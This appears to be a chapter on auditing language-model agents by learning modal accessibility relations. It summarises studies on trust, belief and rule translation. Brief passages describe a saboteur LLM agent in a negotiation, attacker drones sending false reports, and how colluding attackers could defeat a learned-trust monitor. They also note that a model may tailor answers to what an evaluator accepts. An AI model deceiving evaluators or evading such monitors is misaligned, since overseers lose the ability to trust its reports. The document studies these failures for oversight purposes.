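
For a conventional program, an engineer can read the local states from the code. The main risk is leaving out a real possibility.

For an agent built on a language model, an engineer can still describe the surrounding software, including which documents it loads and what each tool can return. But the code doesn't show which of those documents the agent will rely on, so the engineer has to infer this part of the relation from the agent's behaviour.

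### The relation as a matrix

Sulc and Naddour (2026), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, present a way to learn the relation. They replace it with a matrix A, in which the entry A[w, v] is a number between 0 and 1 for how far world v is accessible from world w. Propositions also have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If φ(v) is the degree to which φ is true at v, then:

- □φ at w is the smallest value of 1 − A[w, v] + φ(v) over all worlds v, or 1 if that is less.
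- ◇φ at w is the largest value of A[w, v] + φ(v) − 1 over all worlds v, or 0 if that is greater.

In the first formula, a world with A[w, v] = 0 contributes at least 1, so it can't lower the result, while a world with A[w, v] = 1 contributes φ(v). If every number is 0 or 1, the formulas are Kripke's truth conditions.

*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) illustrates this with a car waiting at a red light. The worlds are the situations the car can be in next, and the matrix specifies the degree to which each is permitted. The traffic rule □(red → ¬move) means that in every permitted next situation, the car does not move if the light is red.

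| Next situation | A: how far it is permitted | φ: does it obey the rule? | 1 − A + φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the car keeps waiting at red | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| it drives off on green | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| it drives through on red | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The smallest value is 0.4, so the rule holds only to degree 0.4. It is this low because the matrix still permits the illegal move to degree 0.6. The formula ◇move, which means that the car may move, holds to degree 0.9 because of the legal move on green.

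Training turns the rule into a loss, a number that measures how far the rule is from being true. In Sulc's example, the loss starts at 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Gradient descent, a standard procedure, then changes the matrix in small steps that reduce the loss. This lowers the permission to drive through on red from 0.6 to about 0.03. The rule then holds to degree 0.97, and the car is still allowed to move on green.

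An ordinary minimum depends only on its smallest term, so it gives gradient descent no information about the others. Sulc and Naddour therefore use a soft minimum, −τ log Σ exp(−x/τ), where x runs over the terms and τ is a small positive number. For n terms, it is never above the true minimum and at most τ log n below it, so the soft version of □φ never overstates how far φ holds in the accessible worlds. With τ = 0.1, the result for the traffic light is still 0.400 to three decimal places.

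The rule alone doesn't determine the matrix, because a matrix that prohibits every move would satisfy it. So training also needs evidence of which moves are permitted.

### Learning from what agents report

Reports of ignorance provide this kind of evidence when the relation represents knowledge. Suppose that at w2 the payment agent reports, "I know that the manager approved the invoice," and, "I don't know whether the goods arrived." Since a is false at w3 and w4, the first report is true only if neither world is accessible from w2. The second requires an accessible world where the goods arrived and another where they didn't. With w3 and w4 excluded, these can only be w1 and w2. The two reports therefore determine the whole row for w2, which matches the original invoice table. They provide no information about the other three rows.

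Sulc tested this on simulated robots in a warehouse with eight shelves and four boxes. There are 70 ways to place the boxes, and each placement is a world. Each of the four robots has a camera that covers some of the shelves. For each shelf, a robot reports that it knows the shelf is occupied, knows it is empty, or doesn't know. The program received the reports for 28 placements but no information about the cameras.

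One version of the program learned every entry of each robot's matrix separately. For robot 2, it recovered the correct row for 25 of the 28 reported placements and for none of the other 42. The entries in those 42 rows kept their starting value of 0.02, so almost no world was accessible and the robot appeared to know everything.

Another version learned one number for each pair of robot and shelf, measuring how strongly a difference on that shelf helps the robot tell two placements apart. It identified every camera's shelves in all five runs and correctly predicted every report for the other 42 placements. It needed 36 parameters instead of 19,600 because Sulc had built in the correct assumption that what a robot can distinguish depends on each shelf separately.

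The learned relation also gave correct answers to questions that never appeared in the training data. For example, if robot 2 sees no box on shelves 3 to 5, the four boxes must be on four of the other five shelves. Robot 2 therefore knows that shelf 1 or shelf 2 is occupied, without knowing which. The relation also gave correct answers to questions about what one robot knows about another's knowledge.

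Simpler methods did about as well on the original reports. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, predicted 99% of the reports for the other placements. A possible-worlds model built by hand predicted all of them. It assumed that each robot sees the shelves whose contents it always reports knowing.

### A faulty camera

Sulc then made robot 3's camera always show shelf 7 as occupied. In the 35 placements where that shelf is empty, the robot reports knowing that it is occupied. In four of these, it also sees boxes on shelves 5, 6 and 8, counts four boxes, and concludes that shelves 1 to 4 are empty, although one of them holds the fourth box. These four false conclusions bring the total to 39 false reports.

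After training on all 70 placements, Sulc measured how far each learned relation met the conditions for knowledge. For condition T, the score is the average of the entries that make each world accessible from itself. Robot 3 scored 0.48, and the other robots scored between 0.96 and 0.98. The correct value for Robot 3 is 0.50, because it excludes the actual world in half of the placements. It failed only condition T, like the payment agent with the stale log.

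The result changed when Sulc imposed T during training:

| How training treats T | Robot 3's score on T | Effect on the 39 false reports |
|---|---|---|
| not imposed | 0.48 | the relation fits them as false beliefs |
| imposed exactly | 1 | all 39 remain in conflict with the relation, which reveals the fault |
| imposed softly, as one of several penalties for S5 | 0.98 | the camera seems to work, and only a slightly worse fit remains (0.91 instead of 0.96) |

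An analyst who assumes an agent's beliefs are knowledge could therefore train a relation that appears to confirm the assumption. Sulc recommends imposing only conditions already known to hold.

Some conditions can also appear to hold because of how the matrix is constructed. Sulc and Naddour learned a relation from aircraft engine sensor readings that scored 1.000 for symmetry and 0.998 for transitivity, but randomly shuffled relations did about as well. The formula for the matrix entries could only produce symmetric relations, and transitivity was almost never tested because so few entries were high.

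To detect the faulty camera, the program needed the actual placement of the boxes as well as the robots' reports. A similar check on the payment agent would require staff to count the goods. The robots' reports also followed directly from what their cameras showed, whereas a language model may give the answer it expects an evaluator to accept. The learned relation would then describe the model's answers rather than its beliefs.

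### Learning from what agents do

Records of behaviour have gaps too. In another of Sulc's studies, a program learned which moves were permitted at a crossing from the behaviour of 300 simulated drivers. The drivers entered only on green, with no pedestrian within three metres and no emergency vehicle. Pedestrians crossed only when the drivers' light was red, so the records included no case of a driver meeting a pedestrian on green. A network trained on the records alone later flagged none of the cars that entered on green with a pedestrian on the crossing.

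Sulc then added the written rule that a car must never be on the crossing with a pedestrian, and condition D, which here means some move is always permitted. The program now flagged all of these cars. It also flagged 29% of those that entered with a pedestrian one or two metres away, which the written rule didn't cover. Where the rule prohibited driving on, D implied that the car could wait, although no driver had ever waited at green. The program wrongly flagged all such waits without D, even with the rule applied as a filter, and 24% of them with D. A log of correct payments has the same limitation if no supplier in it ever invoiced for missing goods.

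In a third study, each world was a hypothesis about a proposed code change, either that it was correct or had one of six types of bug. Seventeen reviewers, 16 of them language models, examined 328 changes. The program learned which reports each reviewer might give under each hypothesis, then consulted the reviewers from cheapest to most expensive until it could accept or reject the change. It decided 86.7% of the changes correctly. Accepting every change that passed its automatic tests was right 93.6% of the time, and logistic regression on all the reports reached 98.5%. The program's errors came from rounding the degrees to 0 or 1. For example, if a reviewer raised a particular false alarm on 9% of correct changes, rounding treated that alarm as impossible for a correct change, so one false alarm was enough to reject it.

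Sulc also trained a relation that represents which sentences can follow which in a five-sentence story. It put 26.1% of scrambled stories in exactly the right order. A simpler program that predicted each sentence's position separately ordered 19.8% correctly, and was almost as good at ordering pairs of sentences.

### Learning who believes what about whom

A relation learned from simple questions about belief can also be used to answer nested ones. Sulc uses stories like this one: Anne and Bob are in the kitchen, the ball is in the box, Bob leaves, and Anne moves the ball to the basket. Each world is a set of events that may have happened. Bob missed the move, so the only world he considers possible is the one where the ball was put in the box and nothing else happened.

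A neural network reads the story from each person's point of view and estimates which events that person saw. These estimates determine the person's accessibility relation. During training, the program received only answers to questions such as where Bob thinks the ball is. To answer where Anne thinks Bob thinks the ball is, the program applies Anne's relation and then Bob's.

| Method | Questions about one person's belief | Beliefs nested four deep |
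|---|---|---|
| Learned relations, on generated stories | 95% | 79% |
| Learned relations, on the Hi-ToM test stories | 99% | 90% |
| Exact rule on Hi-ToM, given who saw what | 100% | 93% |

The same network fell from 68% to 38% when it answered directly instead of through the relations. The language model gpt-oss 120B, which was told the rule, fell from 95% to 66%. When Sulc trained the network with an exact formula for the answer, it reached 100% at every depth, so most of the learned relations' errors on the generated stories came from the soft minimum.

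A program that already has a record of who was in the room can apply the exact rule without any learning. Sulc adds that an ordinary text-processing program could probably extract this information, since the stories follow fixed templates. The study also leaves out lies and private messages, which would need another relation to represent whom each person believes. So it couldn't describe the ordering agent that missed the warehouse's private email to the payment agent.

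### Learning whom to trust

Sulc's last study is about false messages. Five simulated drones must map an area and carry a baton across it. Three work properly, one makes unintentional position errors, and one is an attacker that reports a false position and claims a blocked area is clear. Each drone treats what it observes as knowledge and what other drones report as belief. When the two conflict, the program records the size of the contradiction.

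Let M_ab be the total size of the contradictions between drones a and b, and t_a the trust in drone a, between 0 and 1. The program chooses the trust values that minimise:

Σ M_ab t_a t_b + 7 Σ (1 − t_b)²

The first sum runs over pairs of drones and penalises trusting two that contradict each other. The second sum penalises distrust. If the other trust values stay fixed, the best trust value for drone b is 1 − M/14, where M is the sum of b's contradictions with the other drones, each multiplied by the trust in that other drone. Trust falls to one half when M is 7, and to zero when M is 14 or more.

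| Method | Rounds in which the baton arrived, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Believe every drone | 2 |
| Drop the drone with the most failed checks | 34 |
| Use the three drones with the fewest failed checks | 86 |
| Learned trust | 99 |

Dropping one drone usually removed the attacker but left the inaccurate drone fully trusted. Learned trust scores had a median of 0.53 for the inaccurate drone and an average of 0.01 for the attacker. Ranking the drones by failed checks worked almost as well.

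The method assumes only one attacker. Suppose three of the five drones attack together, support one another's false reports and strongly contradict the two honest drones. Distrusting the three attackers completely carries a penalty of 21, while distrusting the two honest drones carries a penalty of 14, so the formula favours the attackers. An auditor can't assume attackers act alone, since about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

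Sulc and Naddour had earlier tested learned trust on language models. Six instances, one of them a saboteur, negotiated a budget. A text classifier measured how far each statement supported or contradicted the claim that the budget was fair, and the program lowered its trust in agents whose statements conflicted. When the saboteur changed its position politely while an honest agent was loud, the program identified the saboteur in 12 of 15 runs. A language model that read the transcript identified it in 3. But the text classifier alone identified it in 13, so the learned trust relation didn't explain the program's success. The relation did show how much trust each agent had lost, and the program could trace that loss to particular statements.

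### What the records leave undetermined

In all of these studies, a person chose the worlds and formulas used for training. Collecting more records can't add a distinction that these worlds leave out. Sulc also warns that training on a wrong formula produces a relation that satisfies that formula, and nothing in the loss reveals the mistake.

A high entry may mean that the records contain tests of it and none contradicted it, or that they contain no tests of it. Sulc and Naddour could check a learned relation against the right answer in one case. They hid a network of 16 points and showed the program 60 colourings of the points in which connected points always had different colours. The program recovered all 11 connections without adding any. This required varied colourings, because two unconnected points that never shared a colour would have looked connected. An auditor therefore needs to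 keep the evidence for each entry along with the matrix.

The matrix also grows with the square of the number of worlds. Four invoice worlds combined with every possible subset of 20 documents give about 4.2 million states, and a full matrix over these has about 18 trillion entries. If we assume the agent always knows which documents it has, about 17 million entries remain, and the auditor still needs evidence for them.

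### Translating written rules

Companies also have written instructions, which a language model can translate into code or formulas that a program can test. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogRSI*, used this kind of translation to check rules that a language model had written to improve its own answers about what characters in stories believe. One rule was to assume that if B was present when something happened, A believes that B knows the result, which is wrong if B was asleep.

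The researchers wrote a formal account of who perceives what. In this account, people who are present and awake see an event, and only the listener hears a whisper. They then audited 573 rules as follows:

1. They generated 6,000 small stories and about 85,000 questions, with answers calculated from the formal account.
2. Two language models that hadn't written the rules translated each one into code that decides when the rule applies and what answer it gives.
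3. If both translations gave the same wrong answer to any question, the researchers classified the rule as invalid.

| Result | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 286 |
| Valid | 44 |
| Ambiguous, mostly because the translations disagreed | 84 |
| Almost never applies | 159 |

Of the 330 rules that the audit could classify as valid or invalid, 86.7% were invalid. A single counterexample makes a rule invalid even if it is right in thousands of other cases, so this percentage doesn't measure how often the rules are wrong. Testing whether a rule improved accuracy didn't reveal which ones were invalid. Valid rules lowered accuracy by 1.22 points on average and invalid ones by 1.47, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason the tests didn't separate them is that 116 of the invalid rules failed only in situations that the training stories never included, such as sleep, lies and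 private conversations.

Using two translators protects against a mistake that only one of them makes, but both may misread a rule in the same way. The audit's result also depended on the output limit. In the first run, one translator reached that limit on 253 rules, and the audit found only 165 invalid. Repeating those translations with a larger limit produced the higher figure.

A correct translation of a rule may still poorly describe the agent that has it. On stories that contradicted a rule, adding the rule turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 8.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% on random stories. Removing the conditions for when each rule applied barely changed accuracy on a separate set of test stories. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the language model treats its rules as general hints. An auditor who translated the payment agent's instructions would learn what it was told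 to do, but would still have to test whether it does so.

### Can the language model also do the reasoning?

A language model can make mistakes when it is given the whole description and asked what follows from it. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that most language models at the time were clearly weak at even uncontroversial conditional and modal inferences. *ModalBench*, a set of 1,500 problems from 2026, covers five modal logics, including S4 and S5. Three language models that reasoned step by step answered 73% to 91% of the problems correctly. They did worst, at 65% to 75%, on the logic that places no conditions on the accessibility relation.

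All three tended to reason as if the logic were S5. They applied the Euclidean condition where it doesn't hold, by up to 56 percentage points. This could lead an auditor who relied on these language models to wrongly conclude that the payment agent that never notices a missing receipt knows that it doesn't know whether the goods arrived.

Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, tested whether language models follow the conditions they are given. The two problems in each of their 160 pairs have the same premises and conclusion but different conditions, which reverse the correct answer. For example, suppose p is true in the actual world. If the accessibility relation is symmetric, every world accessible from the actual one has access to a world where p is true, because it has access back to the actual world. If the relation is only reflexive and transitive, some accessible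 worlds may not have access to such a world.

A language model scored on a pair only if it answered both problems correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and always giving the same answer would score 0%. Linking each condition to a fixed answer without reading the formula would score 50%. Four of the five models scored between 2.5% and 25% when they answered directly. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65%, and many of its failures were answers in the wrong format. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 4.4% to 88.1% when it reasoned before answering, though Andrieu and Sileo warn that this reasoning can still use a condition that nobody stated.

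The auditor can avoid these errors by using the language model only to translate and a model checker to work out what follows. The translation may still be wrong. Suppose the company's instruction is "pay only when you know the goods have arrived". Both translators might write ALWAYS(DOES pay → Bg), which requires only that the agent believe the goods have arrived, although the company meant Kg, which requires that it know. The two formulas differ when the agent pays because of a stale log, since it then believes g without knowing it. The auditor can describe this case to whoever wrote the instruction and ask whether the payment would have broken the instruction.
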